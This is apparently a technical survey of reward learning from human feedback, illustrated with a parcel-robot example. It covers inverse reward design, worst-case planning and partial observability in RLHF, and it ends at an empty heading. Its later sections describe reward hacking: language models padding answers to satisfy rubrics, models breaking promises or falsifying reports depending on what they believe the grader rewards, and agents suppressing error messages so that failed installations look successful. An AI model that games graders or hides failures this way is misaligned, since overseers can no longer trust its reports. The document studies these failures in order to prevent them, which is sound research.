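Exponential discounting may itself be the wrong form, since research in the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome t minutes away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. With k = 0.075, damage 20 minutes away gets a weight of 0.4. But if the owner plans the trip a day ahead, the travel time and the damage are almost equally distant, so she weights them almost equally. Up to a common factor, the lawn is then worth about −7.9 and the path −5. She therefore plans to take the path, but crosses the lawn when she reaches the gate.

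*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such a person's behaviour alone generally does not reveal enough about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the model has the right discount curve. Asking the owner a day ahead which route she wants would provide information that her trips do not, but the designer must still decide whether to follow her plan or her impulse.

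### How large the error can get

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in a learned reward with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. A discount factor close to the right one therefore doesn't guarantee a reward with similar best policies, though they had expected in 2022 that it would lead to one.

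This happens because potential shaping cancels exactly under only one discount factor. Suppose the owner's γ is 0.98 per minute, but the learner assumes 0.99. From how often she accepts some option, the learner infers that it is worth 1 to her. An immediate reward of 1 would fit, but so would a loss of 197 now and a gain of 200 a minute later, because −197 + 0.99 × 200 = 1. Under her real γ, this second reward is worth −197 + 0.98 × 200 = −1, so maximizing it would mean refusing an option that she wants.

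A wrong transition probability can cause a similar failure. The returns of −143 for a damaged crossing and 127 for an undamaged one fit the old garden if half of all crossings do damage. If the real chance of damage is 48%, the returns average −2.6, and the robot prefers the lawn to the path.

Both examples need large rewards that almost cancel out. A learner that favours small rewards would not choose such rewards, so the theorems show that success isn't guaranteed, but not that learners usually fail. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In the extreme case where only one transition has a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because discounting no longer affects which policy is best.

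They also prove that in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, small changes in the observed behaviour can lead to very different inferred rewards. For example, with β = 1, an owner takes the path 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if the lawn is better by 0.01. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, and telling them apart takes tens of thousands of trips. But confusing them loses only 0.01 of reward per trip. The distance ignores the scale of the rewards, so it can be at its maximum even when the wrong choice loses almost no reward.

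*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It bounds the error in the inferred reward, with simpler versions of the bound for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about how the world works. Its experiments in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, suggest that typical errors can be much milder than the worst case. Skalse and Abate object that the paper measures errors by subtracting one reward from the other, and that it assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Many of its results also need a mathematical condition that may not hold in practice. These objections weaken the bound more than they weaken the experimental results.

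### Biases that make people easier to read

A person's bias makes inference worse when the learner misunderstands it, but a learner that understands the bias may infer the person's goals better than if the person were rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies this by representing each irrationality as a change to the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. A short-sighted person, for instance, might use too small a discount factor.

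"Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference" shows that an irrational person can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, if the robot models her correctly. Suppose the parcel robot has to distinguish goal S from goal M, which adds a penalty of only 1 for the lawn. A perfectly rational owner crosses the lawn under both goals, so her choice doesn't show which one she has. If she exaggerates damage fourfold, crossing the lawn feels like −6 under M and she takes the path, but under S she still crosses. A robot that knows about the exaggeration can then identify her goal from a single trip.

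A robot that does not model the bias would infer the wrong goal. If S, M and L start out equally likely and the robot assumes an unbiased owner with β = 1, it assigns L a probability of 0.85 after one trip by the path, even if her real goal is M. The bias therefore helps only a designer who has established its form and size, and an error about either can cancel the advantage.

### People who are still learning what they want

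A human may also choose badly because she does not yet know what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The human sees the reward from each choice, but the robot assisting her sees only which option she chose.

They found that people who do better on their own do not always do better with the robot's help. Suppose trips by one route go well 80% of the time and trips by the other 40%. An owner who repeats a route after a good trip and switches after a bad one uses the better route 75% of the time, so 70% of her trips go well. Her strategy is poor, but a robot that understands it can infer from each repeat or switch how the last trip went. It can then learn which route is better and raise her success rate to 80%. An owner who kept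 a careful tally and rarely switched might do better alone but give the robot less information.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make weaker assumptions about how the human learns and allow many states instead of one. For a human whose mistakes fade over time, copying her last choice separately in each state still works, with an extra loss of at most 1 per state instead of 1 in total.

A learner that treats an owner's early and late choices as equally good evidence can do much worse than one that copies her last choice. Suppose an owner with goal L crosses the lawn ten times before she notices the damage, and then always takes the path. With β = 1, the first ten trips add 30 to the log-odds of S, so the learner needs ten trips by the path to return to even odds. A robot that copied her last choice would switch to the path after one trip.

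Copying works less well when the human never stops making mistakes. If her estimates of the rewards converge but her choices remain Boltzmann-rational, her last choice may be a mistake. Counting her choices avoids this problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture but have not proved that a method exists whose policy approaches hers at a guaranteed rate.

### Checking the choice model

The designer can check a choice model by setting aside some of the owner's choices and predicting them. For example, a learner that has settled on goal S with β = 1 predicts that the earlier owner, who gives later damage a weight of 0.4, will cross on 95 of 100 trips. She crosses on only about 65, so the model is clearly wrong.

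But if the learner can also adjust β, it will find that S with β = 0.2 predicts 65 crossings and fits perfectly. The designer then has to test the fitted model under new conditions. Suppose a shortcut reduces the path to 4 minutes. The model predicts that she will cross 60% of the time, but her real rate is 40%. Fifty trips would usually be enough to notice the difference. No such test can distinguish a rational owner from her contrary twin, however, because they make the same choices under all conditions.

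The designer can also simulate owners with known goals and see whether the learner recovers them. Here, she would simulate owners with goal L whose weights on the damage range from 1 down to 0, and find that the learner starts to infer S instead when the weight falls just below 0.5. This shows how much an owner can discount the damage before the learner gets the goal wrong, but it tests only the biases she thought of.

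The designer can run a similar test with real people by giving them a known goal to pursue, as in the calibration by Ghosal and colleagues. In their simulations, the fitted β also helped when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model does not describe. The parcel example shows why fitting β can help. If the designer asks the discounting owner to pursue goal L, she crosses 65% of the time, and the best-fitting β is 0. With that β, the robot would ignore her choices instead of drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

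It is important to estimate β separately for each known goal, because the difference between the estimates is the warning sign and pooling hides it. Her β is 1 when she pursues goal S and 0 when she pursues the other goal. Pooling equal numbers of trips under both goals gives a β of 0.21, and with this value the robot would still drift towards S by about 0.18 per observation.

When there is no known goal to test with, the designer can fit β separately for each candidate goal. If the best value is close to 0 for all of them, no candidate explains what the owner does. Suppose the owner crosses the lawn except when the neighbour's dog is out, which is half of all days. Her β is then 0 under both S and L, as if she picked routes at random. A model that included the dog would predict every trip, so the designer would know that a consideration had been missing and that the owner was not careless.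 Until the designer finds the missing consideration, the robot should stop learning from these trips and ask the owner which way to go.

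## Treating a written reward function as evidence

A designer can write a goal down as a reward function instead of inferring it from the owner's trips, but the function may leave out something that matters. Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore treats the written function as one more piece of feedback.

"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer picks her reward function, the proxy, because it makes the robot behave well in a training environment. The proxy is therefore informative only about what mattered in that environment. In the paper's example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. Her proxy has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives through the lava. But a reward with a large lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so she could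 equally well have meant that one.

### What a proxy reveals

The observation model is

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy induces)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with proxy reward functions as the options. Each proxy's value is the true return of the robot's behavior in the training environment when given that proxy.

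Suppose the parcel robot's owner writes its reward in a paved yard with no lawn, where the robot can take the 5-minute path or an 8-minute detour. She could write "minutes only" or "minutes plus 6 for the lawn", and she writes the first. Both proxies send the robot along the path, which returns −5 under goal S and under goal L. Under either goal, the probability that she writes "minutes only" is

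exp(−5β) / (exp(−5β) + exp(−5β)) = 1/2

The probability of S therefore stays at one half, whereas a robot that reads the proxy literally is certain of S.

The proxy does make some goals much less likely. We can add a third goal, D, under which the owner enjoys long trips and every minute earns +1, and let her write that reward down too. With β = 1, the probability that she writes "minutes only" is 0.488 under either S or L but 0.045 under D. If the three goals start out equally likely, seeing "minutes only" lowers the probability of D from a third to 0.04.

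The same words would mean something else if she had written them in the real garden. There, "minutes only" makes the robot cross the lawn. With S and L as the candidates and β = 1, the probability of S rises to 0.953.

### Computing the posterior

The probabilities of all the proxies the designer could have written must add up to 1. The normalising constant that ensures this depends on the true reward, so it doesn't cancel in Bayes' rule. Leaving it out would favour goals that score everything highly. For example, adding 4 to the return of every trip under L changes no preference, but without the constant, at β = 1, the robot would consider the altered goal about 55 times as likely as L.

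The constant is hard to compute because each proxy in the sum poses its own planning problem: what would the robot do under this reward? Six weights with ten possible values each already give a million proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations:

- Draw a random sample of proxies, plan for each one, and sum over the sample. Including the candidate true reward in the sample helped in practice.
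- Sum over trajectories instead of proxies. This turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment and then learns as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

### Acting on what remains uncertain

A risk-neutral planner maximises expected return, which is equivalent to planning with the average of the candidate rewards, so it ignores how much they disagree. Given the reward function written for the yard, it is indifferent between the two routes in the garden because both have an average return of −5. A worst-case planner compares the lowest return of each route, −8 for the lawn and −5 for the path, and takes the path.

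The worst case depends on where each goal's zero lies. Add 4 to both returns under L again:

| | Lawn | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Goal S | −2 | −5 |
| Goal L, plus 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Worst case | −4 | −5 |

The planner now crosses the lawn, although each goal still ranks the routes as it did before. To avoid this, the robot needs a common reference point, such as the behaviour that the proxy induced in training, here a trip by the path. Measured relative to that trip, the lawn scores +3 under S and −3 under L, and the path scores 0 under both. The added 4 cancels out, so the worst-case planner takes the path again.

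This reference point worked best in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also tried setting the starting state's value to zero, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is.

The planner can apply the worst case to the whole trip or separately to each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic because it can use one candidate reward that penalises grass at one step and another that penalises gravel at the next, even if no single candidate penalises both. It was also more robust in the comparison. The robot had only a sample of candidate rewards, and stepwise planning needs just one bad score for each dangerous terrain, rather than a single candidate that scores them all badly.

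### The Lavaland experiments

The main experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The robot had to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the designer had never considered lava. There were four versions:

- The robot can recognise lava, but its proxy was written for a map without any.
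- Two sensors agree about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- The robot sees only 50 numbers per cell, and a linear model fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target turns them into a reward.
- The robot sees the same numbers, but a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target.

The researchers compared a robot that maximised the proxy with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, and counted the runs that entered lava. The IRD robots reliably avoided lava in the first two versions and did about as well in the third, where nobody had given them a way to recognise it. The fourth was much harder for every method, because the classifier often mistook at least one lava cell for the target.

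These results show that the inference can produce caution in the right places, but the test was easy for a cautious robot. Lava covered only 5% of the map, so avoiding it rarely makes the task much harder, and a robot that never moved would get a perfect score by this measure. The designers were also simulated.

### One reward for each environment

A proxy that must work in many environments is hard to write, because a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The method multiplies the IRD likelihoods of all the proxies to infer one common reward, and the robot then plans with the average of the posterior. For the parcel robot, a second proxy written for the real garden would be enough.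 If it sends the robot along the path, the probability of L rises from 0.5 to 0.953 at β = 1.

They tested this with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people who adjusted the motion of a simulated robot arm around a person and a vase. Participants moved sliders that set the reward's weights until the robot followed a path shown to them. On average, separate designs took 51.4% less time than a joint one and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found them easier. In both studies, separate designs still had lower regret when the researchers also applied IRD to the joint proxy, so the gain did not come only from the inference.

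In further grid-world studies with five terrain types in total, separate designs did better when each environment contained three or four of the types, but not when it contained two or all five. With two, the joint task was already easy, and with five, each separate task was as hard as the joint one. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were shown the right behaviour, so the studies don't cover designers who are still working out what the robot should do.

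### Choosing the questions and the environments

Suppose the training garden also has a paved shortcut that takes 1 minute. Every sensible proxy sends the robot along it, so the owner's choice of proxy again reveals nothing about the grass. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by restricting her choice. The robot offers her two proxies, one that would send it across the lawn and one that would send it along the path. She would have written neither, but her answer distinguishes S from L.

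A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of five proxies can give only five different answers. Comparing the proxies in pairs reveals the designer's full ranking, which is one of 120 possible orders. The method selects the small set of proxies for which the designer's answer is expected to be most informative. In another version, the designer sets one or a few weights while the robot fixes the rest.

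The researchers tested the method on choosing flights and on a navigation task with 20 objects to approach or avoid, using simulated designers whose β was given to the learner. Small sets chosen at random led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions, although larger sets did better on the first question. Actively choosing the sets improved results further. When the true reward included interactions between features, a learner that assumed a weighted sum ended up with little uncertainty but high regret in new environments.

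Questions of this kind can't reveal the weight of something missing from the training environment, so the owner of the paved yard has to see a lawn for its weight to be learned. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot propose new environments for this purpose. After each proxy, the robot updates its belief by IRD and picks the environment where it expects the next proxy to reduce its uncertainty most. The designer then revises her reward to work there.

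The test used a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, with a reward of six weighted features. Starting from six different environments, the method led to lower regret with simulated designers than proposing random or crowded roads (p < 0.05). It also beat using the designer's latest proxy unchanged. Some of its most useful proposals looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward caused a crash.

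Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution also designed rewards, in four rounds for each method. The researchers counted collisions, stops and other failures on seven criteria, and the proposed environments led to the fewest failures on average. Several proposals exposed near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found them. But the method can only propose what its simulator contains, so if no simulated yard has a lawn, the owner will not see one before the robot is deployed.

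### When the assumptions fail

IRD assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the owner wrote "minutes only" in the paved yard, but the robot believes she wrote it in the garden. It then assigns S a probability of 0.953 without evidence. The opposite mistake leaves S at 0.5 when the evidence favours it, which at worst leads the robot to ask an unnecessary question. So if the records are unclear, it is safer to assume that she considered fewer environments. What she considered matters more than where she ran her tests, so if she worked in the yard but was picturing the garden, leaving out the grass was informative.

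As with other feedback, the robot must also know the choice set, which here is the set of proxies she could have written. If her software had no field for grass, "minutes only" gives the robot no information, and S stays at 0.5 even in the garden. The true reward must also be in the robot's class of candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if their robot had seen terrain only as colour values, probably no reward in its class would have come close to the true one.

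Multiplying the likelihoods of several proxies also assumes that their errors are independent. An owner who copies one proxy into ten gardens without checking it violates this assumption and causes the same overcounting as a habit does.

Conflicts between proxies can reveal some of these problems. For each training environment, the designer can use the most probable reward to measure how far the behaviour induced by her proxy falls short of the best possible. A large shortfall in one environment means that she made a serious mistake there or that no candidate reward fits all her proxies.

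Worst-case planning can make the robot useless even with a correct posterior, because it ignores probabilities. A robot that thought L only 1% likely would still take the path and lose 2.94 per trip on average. It would also refuse the 2.5-minute gravel track if any candidate gave gravel a large penalty. The 2017 paper points out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

Asking is often better, since a half-minute question that reveals the goal raises the average return of even the first delivery from −5 to −4. If a robot keeps refusing new terrain that the owner then approves, it needs either to ask more questions or to use a less pessimistic planner.

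### The case against optimising a fixed proxy

The warning by Marklund and colleagues about very capable agents with fixed objectives rests on a lower bound. It gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if maximising it is to be safe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here p is an upper bound on the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome named in advance. V is the safety threshold, and v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function. D measures the difference between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one with probability v, and it grows as v shrinks. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so her proxy has to single out a long list of safe ones.

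How demanding this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. The paper argues informally that the real figure is far larger. For an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

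Their first theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so someone who learned that damaging one lawn is bad would learn nothing about damaging the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but they argue that the number of groups needed would still be enormous. That claim is the weakest step in the argument, because people can convey a lot with one general rule.

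The argument also applies to IRD if the robot infers a posterior once and then maximises the average reward under it, because that average is itself a fixed reward function. To avoid this, Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to update the reward through feedback and questions as the agent acts, or limiting how hard the agent optimises. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. The proof does not show how strong the penalty should be.

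### Reward models, rubrics and instructions for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train against a learned reward model or a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade answers. Reward hacking means scoring well on either one in a way its designer did not want. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that pad their answers to satisfy criteria for completeness.

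*Rubric Dropout* (2026) attributes part of the problem to scoring the same criteria at every training step. In its experiments, models trained against one judge exploited the rubrics, as measured against a separate "gold" judge. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random share of the criteria at each step. This makes it harder to exploit any one criterion, but it can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

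Other work keeps several candidate rewards, as IRD does. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) compares three ways to combine the scores of separately trained reward models: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The first two correspond to risk-neutral and worst-case planning. The third would also send the parcel robot along the path, because the lawn's return has a variance of 9 across S and L, while the path's return is the same under both.

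*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the lowest score with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to picking the highest-scoring of several generated answers. It first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of rewards that are plausible given their correlation with the true reward.

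IRD derives its uncertainty from the cases that the designer considered. This matters because reward models trained on similar comparisons may all make the same mistake about something the comparisons never covered, and their agreement would then look like confidence.

Two papers correspond to the two remedies that Marklund and colleagues suggest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) limits optimisation with an algorithm that calibrates how strongly to select for high scores. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty's *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) updates the proxy instead. Its method keeps the reward that a person wrote and uses comparisons to learn a correction for particular transitions, such as −6 for crossing the lawn. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks without language models, this took substantially fewer comparisons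 than learning a reward from scratch.

A written instruction can be a proxy too. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives a language model a person's stated goals for a robot, the robot's plan and some answers to questions, and asks it what else the person might want. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 sessions of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements from the project. For the other 48%, it would have had to ask or wait for the user to notice what was missing.

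## When the human sees only part of what happened

A person who gives careful, consistent feedback can still mislead a learner if she doesn't know everything that happened. When she demonstrates a task, she acts on what she knows at the time, so her actions may not suit the situation she is actually in. The same problem arises when she evaluates a robot, because she judges what she thinks it did, and her verdict may not fit what it actually did.

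### A demonstrator who has to guess

Suppose the path has a gate, and fetching the key takes 10 extra minutes when the gate is locked. The owner has goal L and thinks there is an even chance that it is locked. She therefore expects the path to return −10, and she crosses the lawn, which returns −8. The gate was in fact open, and the robot could see that. With β = 1, the robot's conclusion depends on what it thinks she knew:

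| What the robot assumes she knew | P(lawn given S) | P(lawn given L) | P(S given lawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate was open | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| There was an even chance that it was locked | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.53 |

Choi and Kim (2011) extended IRL to this case by modelling the demonstrator's problem as a POMDP instead of an MDP. The learner then explains each action using what the demonstrator believed at that moment, so it can also account for actions that only gather information. If the owner walks to the corner to look at the gate, a learner that uses an MDP can explain the detour only as a mistake or a liking for the corner.

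Inferring the owner's goal still requires knowing what she saw and what she believed beforehand. Otherwise, different combinations of goal and belief can explain the same action. If she is perfectly rational, her crossing fits goal S whatever she believes about the gate, but it also fits goal L if she thinks the probability that the gate is locked is above 0.3.

Some methods also try to infer wrong beliefs from behaviour. Reddy and colleagues (2018) estimate a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs about how her environment works, and Gong and Zhang (2020) infer the reward and such beliefs together (both cited by Dandekar and colleagues). A wrong belief is part of the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so these methods also need an assumption that does not come from the behaviour itself.

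### An evaluator who sees only the clock

Now the robot makes the deliveries and the owner stays indoors. She has goal L, but she sees only how long each delivery took. An alley behind the house also takes 2 minutes and avoids the grass. It is nearly always blocked, but she does not know that. When a parcel arrives after 2 minutes, she thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the robot crossed the lawn and a 0.8 probability that it used the alley.

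*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) represents the evaluator's guesses about what happened as a belief matrix B, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible sequence of events. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that sequence after making that observation.

| What she observes | Lawn | Alley | Path | Value to her under L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
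| A 2-minute delivery | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 × −8 + 0.8 × −2 = −3.2 |
| A 5-minute delivery | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Multiplying the matrix by the list of true returns, G, gives the last column. The evaluator is Boltzmann-rational about these values, so she prefers observation o to observation o′ with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]))

This is reward-rational choice with the owner's belief as the grounding function. With β = 1, she prefers the 2-minute delivery 86% of the time. If she had seen the robot on the lawn, she would have preferred the path 95% of the time.

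Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it attributes her answers to what the robot really did. Lang and colleagues show what it learns from unlimited comparisons when the same events always produce the same observation. Up to a constant, the learned return is

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

where O(s) is what she observes when the events s take place. A policy trained on G_obs maximises how good events look to her. Here the lawn and the alley both get −3.2 and the path gets −5. The robot therefore crosses the lawn whenever the alley is blocked, and loses 3 each time. More comparisons would not correct this. Predicting held-out answers would not expose it either, because G_obs predicts all her answers perfectly.

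If the owner thinks the robot crossed the lawn with probability b, she values a 2-minute delivery at −2 − 6b. When b is greater than 0.5, this is below −5, the value of taking the path, so the robot learns to take the path. But it also learns to avoid the alley. At b = 0.8, the lawn and the alley both get −6.8, so the robot takes the path even on the rare days when the alley is clear, and wastes 3 minutes.

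The problem would disappear if the owner knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. Knowing that it always crossed the lawn, she would value every 2-minute delivery at −8. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true expected returns are equal under these conditions, but they consider the conditions unrealistic. The policy also changes during training, so she would have to know about each change.

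### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe the two kinds of failure using two errors. The overestimation error is how much better events look than they are, G_obs − G, or zero if they look no better. The underestimation error is how much worse they look, G − G_obs, or zero if they look no worse. Averaging each error over the trajectories that a policy produces makes it possible to compare the policy with a reference policy:

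- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the evaluator.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and also has a lower true expected return.

The robot that crosses the lawn shows deceptive inflation. Its trips look 4.8 better to the human than they are, and 1.8 better than trips by the path, which look exactly as good as they are. The robot that avoids a clear alley shows overjustification. It gives up 3 minutes because the alley would have looked 4.8 worse to the human than it was.

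Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next. Explaining the work in detail for the whole hour would inform the adviser better but would be a worse use of the meeting.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that does not look best.

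The reason is that a policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Switching from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true one, so the difference grows, which can happen only if the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls.

"Deceptive" does not imply intent here. The parcel robot has no model of what its owner believes, and the feedback rewards trips that she misjudges. Some language models do respond to beliefs about whoever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, giving versions of each opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards completing the task or being honest. These beliefs affected how often the late-stage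 model broke a promise or falsified a report much more than they affected the early-stage model. The experiment varied what the model believed the grader would reward, not what the grader could see.

A policy can also look better than it is and still be the best one available, so an overestimation error alone does not show that training has gone wrong.

### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues work through two examples in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Installing the drivers gives a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way adds a further penalty, set to 1 in the main experiments.

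A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the evaluator sees this log and assigns a probability below 5/6 to a hidden failure, she values the log more than one with a visible error, so standard RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors.

If CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers. Standard RLHF can't teach it to do so as long as the installation has any chance of succeeding. Stopping always produces the same log as a failed attempt with errors suppressed. Attempting the installation with errors suppressed produces either that log or a visible success, so it always looks better on average. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, the agent instead attempts the installation with normal logging. This is called overjustification, because the agent does it to show that it isn't hiding anything, even though stopping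 would be better.

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Suppose the installation works half the time and the detailed log carries a penalty of 1. If the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log means success is above 0.3, the agent learns to skip NumPy and let her assume it is there. If she thinks the probability is below 0.3, the agent learns to produce the detailed log.

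In simulations that varied the penalties and beliefs, the learned behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example and matched the prediction in all but four cases in the NumPy example. The evaluator was also simulated and followed the assumed choice model, so the experiments confirm the calculation but do not measure how often real evaluators cause such failures.

### What a correctly modelled evaluator leaves open

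A learner that knows the belief matrix can relate the owner's answers to what she thought had happened. Suppose it also knows that she cares only about minutes, at −1 each, and about the grass, with an unknown penalty g. Her answers show that a 2-minute delivery is worth 1.8 more to her than a 5-minute one. Under her belief, the difference should be 3 − 0.2g, so g = 6, and the learner recovers goal L even though her answers favoured the lawn.

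A learner whose evaluator sees only part of what happened needs more data than one whose evaluator sees everything. The evaluator would prefer the 2-minute delivery 95% of the time under goal S and 86% of the time under goal L, so each answer is only weak evidence of which goal she has. If the learner starts with even odds, it needs about 46 comparisons on average to reach a probability of 0.953 for L. With full observation, one preference for the path is enough.

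If the learner knows less about what she cares about, other goals may fit her answers equally well. Another owner might not mind damage to the grass but put a penalty of 1.5 on using the alley, perhaps because the neighbours complain. The return is then −2 for the lawn and −3.5 for the alley, so a 2-minute delivery is again worth 0.2 × −2 + 0.8 × −3.5 = −3.2. Both owners give the same answers with the same probabilities, but they want different routes when the alley is blocked.

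Lang and colleagues describe exactly which returns remain possible with unlimited comparisons and the right belief matrix. A return function G̃ fits all the answers if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c adds the same amount to every course of events and does not affect which policy is best. The other term has to belong to both of these sets:

- ker B, the kernel of B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever she observes. In the example, this means raising the lawn's return by 6 and lowering the alley's by 1.5.
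- im Γ, the image of Γ, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. Γ is the operation that adds up the discounted rewards along each course of events.

The ambiguity is the overlap between these sets. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best even in the same environment, because the evaluator's answers lack some information about her goal.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's answers reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases. If the evaluator considers the cases equally likely, rewards of 20 with errors suppressed and 0 with normal logging fit the answers as well as the true rewards of 10 each. An agent that learned the first pair would suppress errors even though its builder had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

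In the NumPy example, only one log is ambiguous. If the log shows nothing after Python is installed, the agent may have installed NumPy quietly or stopped. A change in ker B could raise the return of one of these outcomes and lower the return of the other, but no reward function can do that without also changing the value of logs that the evaluator understands. She can tell when the agent stops immediately and when it tries to install NumPy without Python and fails. Comparing these gives the value of a failure relative to doing nothing. She can also tell when the agent installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. Subtracting the effect of the failure from the value of that outcome gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The value of the silent log then gives the value of a quiet success, so no ambiguity remains.

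To test whether this helps in practice, Lang and colleagues trained agents with and without the correct belief matrix. They gave the learner a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities and repeated each experiment ten times, with the same result each time.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Standard RLHF | Evaluator modelled | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
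| CUDA, 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install with normal log |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Install with normal log | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Quiet success: 0.9 | Stop | Install with normal log | Install with normal log |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Quiet success: 0.1 | Install with detailed log | Install with normal log | Install with normal log |

Modelling the evaluator led to the best choice in three of the four cases. It did not help in the first, where the learner inferred a wrong reward that fit the answers. The second case has similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. So the experiments clearly support modelling the evaluator only for NumPy, where the theory guarantees that it works. In another of their examples, some returns that fit the answers lead to policies even worse than the one standard RLHF would choose.

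### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

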